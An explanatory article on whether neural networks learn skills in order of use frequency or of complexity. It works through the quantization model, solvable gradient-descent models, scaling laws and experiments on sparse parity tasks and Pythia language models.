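# Do neural networks learn skills in order of frequency or in order of complexity? Skill quanta, skill graphs and the loss–complexity tradeoff

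## What is being ordered when a network learns skills?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, that are set during training. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). During training, it learns many separate skills, such as closing brackets, making verbs agree with their subjects, recalling capital cities and adding numbers. It doesn't learn them all at once, and several theories predict which come first. They disagree mainly about whether the order depends on how often a skill is useful on the training data or on how complex the skill is.

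In this debate, a skill is a piece of knowledge or computation that a model either has or lacks. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call such a piece a quantum, by analogy with Planck's packets of energy. One example is continuing the text "2534 + 7261 =", which a model cannot do efficiently from memory when the numbers are large enough. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in such all-or-nothing pieces.

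### Loss and gradient descent

Language models are usually trained to lower their mean cross-entropy loss, a measure of how wrong their predictions are. For each prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is a closing quotation mark, a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The loss is 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 nats at 0.01. The mean loss is the average over all tokens.

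Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of samples, computes for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and shifts the parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

Nothing in this procedure refers to skills. A skill appears because the parameter settings that implement it have a lower mean loss, and the reduction is the product of two quantities. The use frequency, p_k, is the share of training samples on which skill k helps prediction. The per-use saving, δ_k, is how much having skill k lowers the loss on such a sample. A skill that helps on one sample in a hundred and reduces the loss by 2 nats each time lowers the mean loss by 0.02 nats.

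### Three resources, and more than one order

Three resources can limit what a network learns: the number of parameters (N), training samples (n) and training steps (S). The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) treats the same three quantities as governing training, and explains how steps relate to samples. If each step uses a batch of B samples and training passes over the data E times, then S = nE/B.

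Parameters, training samples and training steps each limit the skills a network learns in a different way. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) solves all three cases exactly in a simplified network. When steps are limited, training ends before gradient descent has finished learning some skills, and each skill grows at a rate proportional to its use frequency. When samples are limited, whether the network learns a skill depends only on how many samples of it the training set happens to contain. When parameters are limited, it depends on whether the network has room for the skill.

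"Order" can therefore mean the sequence in which skills appear during one training run, or the sequence in which they appear across finished models of increasing size or trained on increasing amounts of data. These sequences can differ. For example, a long lookup table takes up many parameters, but gradient descent can fill it in without much searching. A parity rule, which determines whether a few particular bits out of a hundred contain an odd number of ones, needs only a handful of neurons, but gradient descent takes a long time to find the right bits. In one large network, the table could well come first. Across increasingly large networks, each trained until it stops improving, the parity rule could appear in models too small to hold the table. This example is hypothetical, but real results can also depend on whether size or data is varied. In the toy experiments of Michaud and colleagues,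 results were noisier when they varied network size than when they varied data, possibly because a network's random starting values influence which skills it learns.

Early large language models mostly saw each sample once (E = 1), so steps and samples rose together. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this holds for every run in the best-known set of scaling experiments, the Chinchilla runs of Hoffmann and colleagues. The order in which a model learns skills during such a run is the same in steps and in samples, so the run alone cannot show which of the two limited learning.

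### Emergence time depends on a threshold

To order skills, we need to know when each one is learned. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's emergence time as the first training step at which performance exceeds a stated threshold. The same definition works with sample count or model size instead of training steps.

Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of threshold for counting a skill as learned: a fixed one, such as 80% accuracy, and a relative one, set as a fraction of the model's own best score on the task. Under a relative threshold, a weak model that peaks at 10% accuracy can count as having the skill at 5%, when it still fails almost every time. The order in which skills emerged was very similar across models under fixed thresholds, and much less so under relative ones.

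Even when two tasks share the same loss threshold, the order in which they cross it can depend on its value. Suppose the loss on one task falls as 10/x and the loss on another as 2/√x, where x counts thousands of steps. At a threshold of 1, the 2/√x task crosses first, at x = 4 against x = 10. At a threshold of 0.1, it crosses last, at x = 400 against x = 100. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) gives the general formula. A task whose loss approaches a floor L∞ as C/x^α crosses the threshold ε at x = (C/(ε − L∞))^(1/α), so changing the coefficient, the exponent or the floor can change the order. No experiment has yet directly tested Wang's larger framework, but the formula follows from algebra and does not depend on that framework.

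### How a smooth average hides sudden gains

The mean loss of a large model usually falls smoothly, and a small example shows how this can happen even if the model learns each skill abruptly. In the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, the strength r of a skill grows along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it approaches 1. With constants chosen for convenience, r = 1/(1 + 99·e^(−0.01·p·t)), where p is the fraction of samples that use the skill and t is the training step. The loss on those samples is (1 − r)². The model uses squared error instead of cross-entropy because this makes the equations solvable. In the example, a common skill is used on two thirds of the samples and a rare skill on the remaining third.

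| Step | Loss on the common skill | Loss on the rare skill | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 600 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 900 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 1,200 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| 1,500 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 1,800 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

If emergence means r > 0.5, the common skill emerges at about step 690 and the rare one at about step 1,380. The last column alone shows one long decline that gradually flattens out, with no sign that the network learns most of the rare skill between steps 900 and 1,500.

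The more skills a network learns, the harder it is to see each one in the average loss. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 small parity tasks that appeared with different frequencies. The loss on each task dropped sharply at its own moment, while the weighted mean loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median task. Natural data do not come with task labels, so the drops are harder to find there. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for them by grouping examples whose losses fell at the same time. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, this picked out the digit positions. To find the skill of carrying a digit as well, they had to split each example's loss into the parts due to movement along different directions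 in parameter space, since a single example can depend on several skills.

Sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve, but gradual learning on every task would also produce one, so a smooth curve is not evidence of sudden gains.

### Power laws, Zipf's law and scaling laws

A power law is a relation of the form y = c/x^a. Multiplying x by a given factor always divides y by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value of x. For example, doubling x halves y when a = 1 and reduces y to about 71% of its previous value when a = 0.5.

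Zipf's law is the best-known case. If the words of a large text are ranked by how often they occur, the word at rank k occurs roughly 1/k times as often as the most common word. In a million-word sample of American English from the 1960s, "the" makes up about 7% of all words and "of", the second most common, about 3.5%. By one count, the hundred most common words account for about half of all printed English, and many thousands of rarer words make up the rest.

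The theories of skill order use this shape. Michaud and colleagues assume that the skill at rank k is used with frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where α > 0. For a toy dataset they set α = 0.4, so the first skill is used about 25 times as often as the tenth and about 630 times as often as the hundredth. The list has no natural end, so there is always a rarer skill left to learn.

A neural scaling law is a power law in a different place, between a network's loss and the resources that went into it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that cross-entropy loss falls as a power law in model size, in dataset size and in the amount of computation, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers now mostly fit the form that *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives as standard:

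L(N, n) = e + a/N^α + b/n^β

Here e is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little data. The exponents tend to be small. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 across six models from Pythia, a family of openly published language models, so each doubling of the number of parameters reduced the loss by only about 6%. The seventh and largest model did not fit this trend.

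Such fits have been useful for setting training budgets. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and concluded that doubling a model's size calls for doubling its training tokens. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this rule still held, although the three sets of figures for the models' parameter counts differed by as much as 15.2%.

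Scaling laws are observed patterns with no agreed cause. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents are not necessarily universal in the way that constants of physics are, and that the power-law form may itself be a product of overly constrained fits. A scaling law also doesn't prove that a network is learning skills with Zipf-like frequencies. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained language-model architectures to predict random walks on graphs and got scaling laws even where the data's correlations had no power-law structure. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) report predicting the data exponent for small language models from two measurable properties of text, neither of which is a count of skills: how quickly the correlation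 between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token.

Most important for the question of order, the formula for L has no term for any particular ability. Two models with the same mean loss may have different skills, and a small model's loss is little help in predicting an ability that only larger models show.

### Three candidate orders

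Take two things that a language model learns to do: close a quotation mark that an earlier word opened, and add two long numbers.

- Frequency order: the model learns to close quotation marks first, because far more of the training text contains an open quotation than a long sum.
- Simplicity order: the model learns to close quotation marks first, because that is a simpler computation than adding and carrying digits, and it would do so whatever the mix of text.
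- Loss–complexity order: the model learns to close quotation marks first, because that skill saves more loss for each unit of complexity that it adds to the network.

The three orders agree on ordinary text, so watching a model learn these two skills in the expected sequence would not favor any of them. They differ when the text changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that closing a quotation mark helps on 1% of samples, saves 1 nat each time and adds 10 units of complexity, while long addition saves 2 nats each time and adds 100 units. The quotation skill then saves 0.001 nats per unit of complexity. If we add ledgers to the training set until addition helps on 2% of samples, frequency order puts addition first. Loss–complexity order still puts the quotation skill first, because addition saves only 0.0004 nats per unit. If addition helps on 10% of samples, it saves 0.002 nats per unit,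 and loss–complexity order also puts it first. Simplicity order puts the quotation skill first in every case.

That last case distinguishes simplicity order from loss–complexity order, though writers often call both "simplicity bias". Simplicity order ignores how much a skill improves prediction, so it implies that a network should learn a trivial rule that hardly helps before a complex rule that helps a great deal. Under loss–complexity order, the network can learn the complex rule first. Much of the usual evidence fits both claims. For instance, language models learn short word patterns before long ones, but short patterns are simple and also reduce the loss a lot. Liu and colleagues add that researchers often don't define simplicity precisely.

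"Complexity" also has more than one meaning. In singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics from which the loss–complexity order comes, it means the learning coefficient, which is small when many nearby parameter settings do almost as well as the best one. Minniti and colleagues arrive at a similar ratio from gradient descent, with a different denominator. They divide a skill's use frequency by its conditional complexity, which is how far the parameters still have to move to make the skill reliable, divided by how effectively the gradient moves them there. Conditional complexity depends on what the network can already do. They point out that computing an eighth power directly is hard, but a network that has learned to square can do it by squaring three times.

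## Why would the most used skills be learned first?

The case for frequency order is easiest to follow in a learner that only memorizes. Two years before Michaud and colleagues published the quantization model, Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed one. Each sample is a single item, such as a word, with its correct label. The learner stores every item and label that it meets. When an item comes up again, the learner gives the stored label, and when a new item comes up, it makes an error. The expected error after n samples is therefore the probability that the next item is new:

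E(n) = Σ_k p_k · (1 − p_k)^n

Here p_k is the probability that a sample contains item k, and (1 − p_k)^n is the probability that none of n samples contains it. After n samples, items much more common than one in n have almost certainly appeared, while much rarer items almost certainly have not. As n grows, the learner moves from common items to rare ones.

How quickly the error falls depends on the frequencies. If m items are equally common, the error falls roughly as e^(−n/m). If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, it falls as 1/n. If they follow a Zipf-like law, with p_k proportional to 1/k^(1+α), it falls as n^(−α/(1+α)), which is n^(−0.5) for α = 1 and n^(−0.09) for α = 0.1. Of these cases, only the Zipf-like one can produce the exponents below 0.5 reported in scaling experiments.

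Hutter also worked out the curve for the first 20,469 words of a book, more than half of whose distinct words appear only once. A power law fits that curve reasonably well at first, but later the error falls faster because the learner runs out of new words. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, but believes it captures a true reason why loss scales with data as it does. The explanation depends on the items being unrelated. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts this case with data generated by layers of hidden rules, where the learning curve is a single S-shape instead of a power law.

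Chance strongly affects the order in this model, because one sighting is enough to learn an item. The probability that the rarer of two items appears first is its frequency divided by the sum of their frequencies. Items far apart in rank therefore usually appear in order of frequency, but neighbours often don't. With α = 0.4, item 10 comes before item 1 in about 4% of runs, and item 11 comes before item 10 in about 47%.

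### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues replace the items with skills and ask for more than one sighting of each. They start from three hypotheses:

- Many prediction problems break down into a countable list of all-or-nothing skills, and how well a network performs depends only on which ones it has.
- Some skills reduce the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order. Optimally trained networks should learn them in that order, so a larger model or a longer training run simply gets further down the list.
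- The frequencies at which skills help prediction follow a power law.

The power law is p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1), where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. For α = 0.4 the constant is about 3.1, so skill 1 helps on 32% of samples, skill 10 on 1.3% and skill 100 on 0.05%.

Two simplifications turn this into a formula for the loss. Each sample depends on at most one skill, and a sample that depends on skill k has loss b before the network learns the skill and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every skill. The per-use saving is then δ = b − a throughout. A network that has the first K skills has a mean loss of

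L_K = a · Σ_{k≤K} p_k + b · Σ_{k>K} p_k = a + (b − a) · Σ_{k>K} p_k

The last sum is the share of samples that depend on a skill the network lacks. Replacing the sum with an integral from K to infinity gives approximately K^−α / (α·ζ(α+1)), and so

L_K − a ≈ (b − a) / (α·ζ(α+1)) · K^−α

The loss above its floor a falls as a power law in the number of skills learned, with exponent α. For α = 0.4, about 31% of this loss is left after 10 skills, 13% after 100 and 5% after 1,000. Each halving of the remaining loss takes about 5.7 times as many skills.

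### Usefulness is not the same as frequency

Under the hypothesis, networks learn skills in order of how much each one reduces the mean loss, p_k·δ_k. This matches frequency order only because the derivation uses the same δ for every skill.

In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues try other assumptions, including that each skill predicts a particular token and that a network without the skill can only guess tokens by their overall frequency. Learning skill k then reduces the loss from −log p_k to 0 each time the skill is used, so rarer skills help more per use. For α = 0.4, the reduction per use is 1.1 nats for skill 1, 4.4 nats for skill 10 and 7.6 nats for skill 100. Multiplying by the use frequencies gives reductions in mean loss of 0.36, 0.056 and 0.0039 nats, so the most used skills are still learned first. The reduction per use grows only with the logarithm of a skill's rarity, too slowly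 to make up for the fall in frequency.

The exception is a skill used on more than about 37% of samples, because the product p·(−log p) increases with p only up to p = 1/e. Such a skill can come after a rarer one in the order. With α = 2, skill 1 helps on 83% of samples and reduces the mean loss by 0.15 nats, while skill 2 helps on 10% and reduces it by 0.24 nats. Measured scaling exponents suggest much smaller values of α, for which no skill is so common.

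The changed assumption also means the loss no longer follows a pure power law in the number of skills learned, K. It becomes K^−α plus a term in K^−α·log K, which shrinks slowly. By their formula, with α = 0.4, going from 100 to 1,000 skills cuts the loss to 51% of its value, compared with 40% under a pure power law. In their other variant, learning a skill multiplies the probability of the right token by a constant C. Every skill then lowers the loss by log C each time it is used, so the loss again follows a pure power law and the network again learns skills in order of frequency.

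Real savings need not follow any of these formulas. Skill 100 helps 14% more often than skill 110, so skill 110 would be more useful if it saved 15% more per use. But skill 100 would have to save more than 630 times as much per use to be more useful than skill 1. Moderate differences in savings can therefore reorder neighbouring skills without changing the overall trend.

### What every skill has to cost

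To predict how loss falls with parameters, samples or steps, the model needs a rule for how many skills a network learns with a given amount of each resource. Michaud and colleagues assume, separately for each resource, that every skill requires the same amount.

For parameters, they assume that every skill takes up the same number c of parameters. A network with N parameters has room for K = N/c skills, so the loss above its floor falls as N^−α. The argument for frequency order here is about the best use of limited space. If all skills take up the same room and reduce the loss by the same amount per use, the network with the lowest loss holds the K most used skills.

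For scaling with samples, they assume that a network needs the same number τ of examples of every skill. A training set of n samples contains about n·p_k examples of skill k, so the last skill K that the network learns satisfies n·p_K = τ. Since p_K is proportional to K^−(α+1), K grows as (n/τ)^(1/(α+1)) and the loss falls as n^(−α/(α+1)). The network learns any skill with τ examples in its training set, so limited data give frequency order even when skills differ in how much each use reduces the loss. The order is also less subject to chance than in Hutter's model. If items 10 and 11 each need 100 sightings instead of one, the rarer is learned first in about 17% of runs instead of 47%.

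For training steps, they assume that the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k. If skill 1 takes T steps, skill K takes T·K^(α+1) steps, so a network learns (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) skills in S steps. The loss exponent is again α/(α+1). They suggest that if the gradients for learning each skill shrink as a power law down the list, learning times may also grow as a power law.

| Limiting resource | What all skills must share | Number of skills learned | Exponent of the loss | Effect of ten times the resource, α = 0.4 |
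|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | Parameters per skill | Proportional to N | α (0.40) | 10 times the skills; loss above the floor falls to 40% |
| Samples, n | Examples needed per skill | Proportional to n^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) (0.29) | 5.2 times the skills; loss above the floor falls to 52% |
| Steps, S | Learning time multiplied by use frequency | Proportional to S^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) (0.29) | 5.2 times the skills; loss above the floor falls to 52% |

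Skills with unequal costs can come in a different order, which a later section works out.

One consequence, which can be checked without identifying any skills, is that the data exponent should equal α_N/(α_N + 1), where α_N is the parameter exponent. Michaud and colleagues compared published exponents from many studies and judged them too messy to support or contradict this prediction. Their own figures for the Pythia language models fit loosely at best. A parameter exponent of 0.083 implies an exponent of 0.077 for training steps, but they measured between 0.037 and 0.06.

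The model also treats parameters and data as separate limits, so the scarcer one alone determines how many skills a network learns. The researchers list this among its limitations, because in practice one resource can partly make up for the other. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on between 100 and 400 million distinct tokens, repeating the data as many times as helped. Having less data raised the loss more in larger models. A formula that blends the two limits fitted these results better than either the standard additive scaling law or the "Quanta" law that Michaud proposed in 2026. These fits concern only the mean loss, so they bear on how many skills a network learns but not on which ones.

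### The test on multitask sparse parity

To see whether networks can behave as the model describes, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset called multitask sparse parity, in which the skills are known in advance. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits, and exactly one of them is on, indicating which of 500 subtasks to solve. The other 100 are random task bits. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the answer is their parity. Subtask i appears with frequency proportional to 1/i^1.4, so α = 0.4.

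The experiments used networks with one hidden layer, varying the width from 10 to 500 neurons and the training set from 10,000 to 5 million samples. To test the effect of the number of training steps, the networks were trained for up to 200,000 steps, each on a fresh batch of 20,000 samples. The rarest subtask appears about once per batch.

On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped sharply. With more data, parameters or training steps, the networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The mean loss approximately followed a power law in each case. This shows the mechanism can work in a real network trained by gradient descent.

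The theory predicted the order of learning better than it predicted the rates. The time to learn a subtask (to bring its loss below 0.1 bits) was proportional to p_k^−0.81, whereas the theory predicts p_k^−1. Subtask 100 is about 630 times rarer than subtask 1, so the theory predicts that it takes about 630 times as long to learn, but on this trend it would take about 185 times as long. Rarer subtasks still take longer, so the order is the same. The loss also fell faster with training steps than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

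Michaud and colleagues attribute the steeper curve to the rare subtasks being learned sooner than expected. That explains only part of the gap, because putting 0.81 into the derivation gives an exponent of α/(0.81·(α+1)), or about 0.35. Much of the rest could come from the number of subtasks being finite. Going from 50 learned skills to 100 would cut the loss to 76% of its value if there were infinitely many subtasks, but with 500 subtasks the loss falls to about 60%. Nam and colleagues derive a correction of this kind for their solvable model, where it also makes the curve steeper.

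The other two exponents differed from the theory's predictions when the researchers varied α. The parameter exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large, perhaps because a network's size affects both its capacity and how well gradient descent works. The data exponent was higher than predicted for small α. The researchers had stopped each of those runs at its lowest test loss, before the network had learned some of the rarer subtasks. When they also counted subtasks learned after that point, the number grew approximately as n^(1/(α+1)).

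These results are good evidence that networks learn skills in order of frequency when the skills differ in nothing else. The subtasks were designed to differ only in frequency. Each is the parity of three bits, and a network that has not learned one can do no better than an even guess, so learning it saves one bit per use. Simplicity order does not rank equally complex subtasks, but loss–complexity order predicts the same sequence as frequency order, so these results do not show which of those two the network follows.

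### Does gradient descent produce this order?

The quantization model assumes that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k. Nam and colleagues derive this for a simplified network that computes

f(x) = Σ_k a_k · b_k · g_k(x)

The function g_k gives the correct answer, +1 or −1, on samples that use skill k, and 0 on all others. The parameters a_k and b_k stand for two layers of a network. Their product, r_k = a_k·b_k, is the strength of the skill, and the loss on the skill is zero when r_k reaches 1.

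Only samples that use skill k produce a gradient for a_k and b_k, and these make up a share p_k of the data. If the two parameters start out equal and gradient descent takes very small steps, the strength changes at the rate

dr_k/dt = 2η · p_k · r_k · (1 − r_k)

where η is the learning rate. The S-shaped curve starts slowly because the gradient for a_k is proportional to b_k and the other way round, and both start small. The time at which the skill reaches a strength of ε, starting from r_0, is

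t_k = 1/(2η·p_k) · ln[(1/r_0 − 1) / (1/ε − 1)]

The logarithm is the same for every skill, so t_k is proportional to 1/p_k and grows as k^(α+1). This is why, in the earlier two-skill example, the skill used half as often took twice as many steps to emerge.

Nam and colleagues use the same equations to recover the quantization model's exponents for steps, samples and parameters. They add one for compute, defined as parameters multiplied by steps. With the best choice of parameters and steps, the loss falls with an exponent of α/(α+2), or 0.17 for α = 0.4. The best choice is to train just long enough to learn the last skill the network has room for.

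Michaud's description of a network that finishes one skill before starting the next holds only for the most used skills. Nam and colleagues call this stage-like training and show that it needs a small starting strength. Their formulas also imply that it breaks down for less used skills. The time a skill takes to grow from 5% to 95% strength is a fixed fraction of its emergence time, but the gap before the next skill emerges shrinks to a fraction of about (α+1)/k for the kth skill. With α = 0.4 and a starting strength of one millionth, the stages already overlap from the third skill onwards. The skills still emerge in order of use, because in this model no skill affects the growth of another.

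#### Checking the solvable model against networks

The simplified network is given the functions g_k, but a real network has to discover them, so Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single three-bit parity task to measure the difference. It learned at 1/22 of the model's speed and required about 800 samples and four hidden neurons. They then used these constants to predict when a network would learn each of five such tasks, with α = 0.6. The predictions agreed with the average of at least ten runs for steps, samples and parameters. The 800 samples and four neurons correspond to τ and c in the quantization model. The same values worked for all five tasks, but all five were three-bit parities.

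They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on five tasks with α = 0.9. The time at which each skill reached 5% of full strength grew as k^1.9, as predicted, so the fifth skill took about 21 times as long as the first. This result is not directly comparable with the p_k^−0.81 of Michaud and colleagues, which appears to agree less well with prediction, because they timed the near-completion of 500 skills rather than the first signs of five.

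With limited data, the real networks learned less from a few examples of a skill than the solvable model predicted, and then improved more abruptly. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the more common ones. If so, rare skills need extra examples, so skills may not be equally hard to learn, as the theory assumes, and networks would learn them even more strictly in order of frequency than it implies.

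#### When the network has to find each skill

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in which finding the skills is the hard part. The function to learn is a sum of many terms, each of which responds to one direction in a d-dimensional space and has its own strength, s. The neurons of a two-layer network start out pointing in random directions, and gradient descent turns them towards the right ones, using one fresh sample at each step. Every input involves all the terms, so learning one term can affect the learning of another.

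Their argument begins with a single neuron and a single direction. Let u be the squared overlap between them, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are aligned. For a random start it is about 1/d. In the simplest case that they treat, u grows at a rate of about 8·s·u², which has the solution

u(t) = u(0) / (1 − t/t*), where t* = 1 / (8·s·u(0))

If u starts at 0.001, it reaches only 0.002 halfway to t*, 0.01 at 90% of t* and 0.1 at 99%. The neuron then aligns almost immediately. The loss stays flat until about t* and then drops by s²/2. A term with half the strength takes twice as long to learn.

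This is harder to show when a network learns many terms together. Ren and colleagues prove that it still approximately holds if training starts from very small parameters, the learning rate is small enough, and there are few terms compared with dimensions. While all neurons are small, they barely influence one another. Once a neuron has matched a term, that term disappears from the error, and the remaining neurons can turn towards other terms. If the strength of the term at rank k is k^−β, with β > 1/2, the network learns it at a time proportional to k^β. The sudden drops in error add up to a smooth power law in training time with exponent (2β − 1)/β.

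However, every input involves every term, so all the terms have a use frequency of 1, and the order in which they are learned depends entirely on their strength, meaning how much each contributes to the output. The result supports the idea that gradient descent learns separate skills one after another, at times set by the size of their signals. Skills would then be learned in order of frequency if use frequency is the main reason some signals are larger than others.

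Luck also affects the order, because t* depends on the product of strength and starting overlap. A weak term can be learned first if some neuron happens to start out pointing almost the right way. Nam and colleagues saw something similar in networks of limited size. In a few runs, a network used its neurons on a less frequent skill and failed to learn a more frequent one, which they tentatively attribute to the starting values.

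#### What gradient descent does with unequal savings

In the model of Nam and colleagues, every skill has a correct output of the same size, but the equations are easy to extend to outputs of different sizes. If the correct output for skill k has size s_k, the skill's early growth rate is proportional to p_k·s_k, and learning it reduces the loss per use by δ_k = s_k²/2. Apart from a logarithmic factor, its emergence time is proportional to 1/(p_k·√δ_k). The result of Ren and colleagues has the same form with p_k = 1, since a term of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s to learn and reduces the loss by s²/2.

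Under squared error, gradient descent therefore gives more weight to frequency than the quantization model's hypothesis about usefulness does. Suppose one skill helps on 10% of samples, and another helps on 4% but reduces the loss four times as much each time. The second reduces the mean loss 1.6 times as much, so it should come first in order of usefulness. But its early growth rate is only 0.04 × √4 = 0.08, against 0.10 for the first, so gradient descent learns the more frequent skill first. If the second skill reduced the loss nine times as much per use, its rate would be 0.12, and gradient descent would learn it first.

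## Do language models contain separate skills whose use can be counted?

In multitask sparse parity, the experimenters write the list of skills and decide how often the network sees each one. Nobody has such a list for ordinary text. To test whether a language model learns skills in order of frequency, we would have to identify its skills, estimate how often each one is needed in the training text, and find out when the model learned each one. Michaud and colleagues tried the first two steps on the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a text collection.

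### Losses on single tokens

They ran models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back) on about 10 million tokens of test text, and recorded each model's loss on every token. The mean loss scaled with the number of parameters with the exponent of 0.083 mentioned earlier, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured.

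Loss varies widely from token to token. The most common loss is close to zero, meaning that the model predicts the token almost perfectly, and larger models predict more tokens this well. Most of the mean loss comes from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gave a probability of between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000.

In multitask sparse parity, the losses cluster near one bit for unlearned subtasks and near zero for learned ones. The Pythia language models' losses on tokens don't form two such clusters, so the simplest form of the quantization model, in which every skill has the same two losses, does not describe language models. A looser form that lets these losses vary could still describe them, because tokens differ in how hard they are to guess without a skill and in how predictable they are with it.

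Michaud and colleagues also tracked the loss on individual tokens across the models. On some tokens, the loss stays high up to a certain model size and then drops. More typically, it falls at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several. For example, knowing that a name comes next after "The capital of France is" would lower the loss on "Paris" somewhat, knowing that the name is a city's would lower it further, and knowing the fact would remove most of the rest. If a model picks up these skills at different sizes, its loss on the token falls in several steps. If this interpretation is right, most tokens in natural text are polygenic.

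The same idea explains why performance on some benchmark tasks improves gradually with model size and on others abruptly. Tasks with gradual improvement would draw on skills spread along the list, while those with abrupt improvement would draw on a single skill or a few adjacent ones.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Pythia included one training run for each model size, so a sharp drop between two sizes could be due to chance. The researchers say that several runs with different random starting values would be a better test. The labelling also assumes the hypothesis, because each label describes how a curve would arise if skills were discrete. A gradual curve is labelled "polygenic" whether or not several skills produced it.

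### Grouping tokens by their gradients

To find the skills, Michaud and colleagues compared the gradients of the loss on different tokens. If a model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, the same parameters should matter for both, and the gradients should point in similar directions. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the tokens. They took 10,000 tokens from the Pile's test text that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, or a probability above 90%. A model that predicts a token this well must have some mechanism for it, and they expected such tokens to be monogenic more often than others.
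2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token, using only the parameters in the model's main processing layers.
3. Rescale every gradient to the same length, so that only its direction counts.
4. Compare every pair of tokens, about 50 million pairs in all, and give each pair a similarity score based on the angle between its gradients.
5. Apply spectral clustering, a method that treats the scores as links of different strengths and divides the tokens into groups with strong links inside them. The researcher chooses the number of groups.

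With 400 clusters, many but not all made sense to a human reader. Most contained a single predicted token, usually predicted for the same reason each time. One cluster instead contained continuations of numbered sequences, where the correct token was a different number in each example. The same procedure on a small model trained on simple stories produced clusters for the comma after a phrase such as "One day", the quotation mark that opens a character's speech, and "time" after "Once upon a".

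Michaud and colleagues left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, because such tokens are very common and the method grouped them badly. The count therefore omits one of the most used skills. The method also assumes that each token belongs in exactly one cluster, although most tokens seem to be polygenic, and the researchers call this assumption "likely unrealistic". They applied the method only to the smallest Pythia model because it requires a lot of computation.

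### How well do the cluster sizes match the prediction?

If skills have the frequencies that the quantization model assumes, cluster size should fall with rank k as k^−(1+α). This is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the Pythia exponent of α = 0.083 gives it a slope of −1.08. The measured slope depends on how many clusters the researcher asks for, so Michaud and colleagues plotted the sizes for many choices and measured the slope of the outer edge of all the curves together. It was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, where cluster size fell by a factor of about 17 instead of the predicted 12.

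They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, based on two checks with known answers. In the first, they trained a network on multitask sparse parity, with the slope set to −1.4, and clustered 10,000 samples it had solved. The method returned a slope of about −1.1. In the second, they generated noisy artificial gradients for 1,000 subtasks and varied the true exponent from 0.8 to 1.5. The estimates tracked the true values, with errors of around 0.2.

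Small clusters are one source of error. If 10,000 tokens were spread over 1,000 skills with the predicted frequencies, the 100th skill would have about 12 tokens and the 1,000th one token. Moving a few tokens from one cluster to another can noticeably change the slope.

The result is good evidence that some of the groups are much larger than others, with sizes falling off very roughly as a power law. It constrains α only weakly, because α is the steepness of the slope minus 1, and a slope of −1.24 with an error of 0.2 allows any α between 0.04 and 0.44. Doubling the number of learned skills would remove 3% of the loss above its floor if α is 0.04, and 26% if it is 0.44. The method also made the slope too shallow by 0.3 in the parity check, and the same bias in Pythia would put the true slope near −1.5, further from the prediction.

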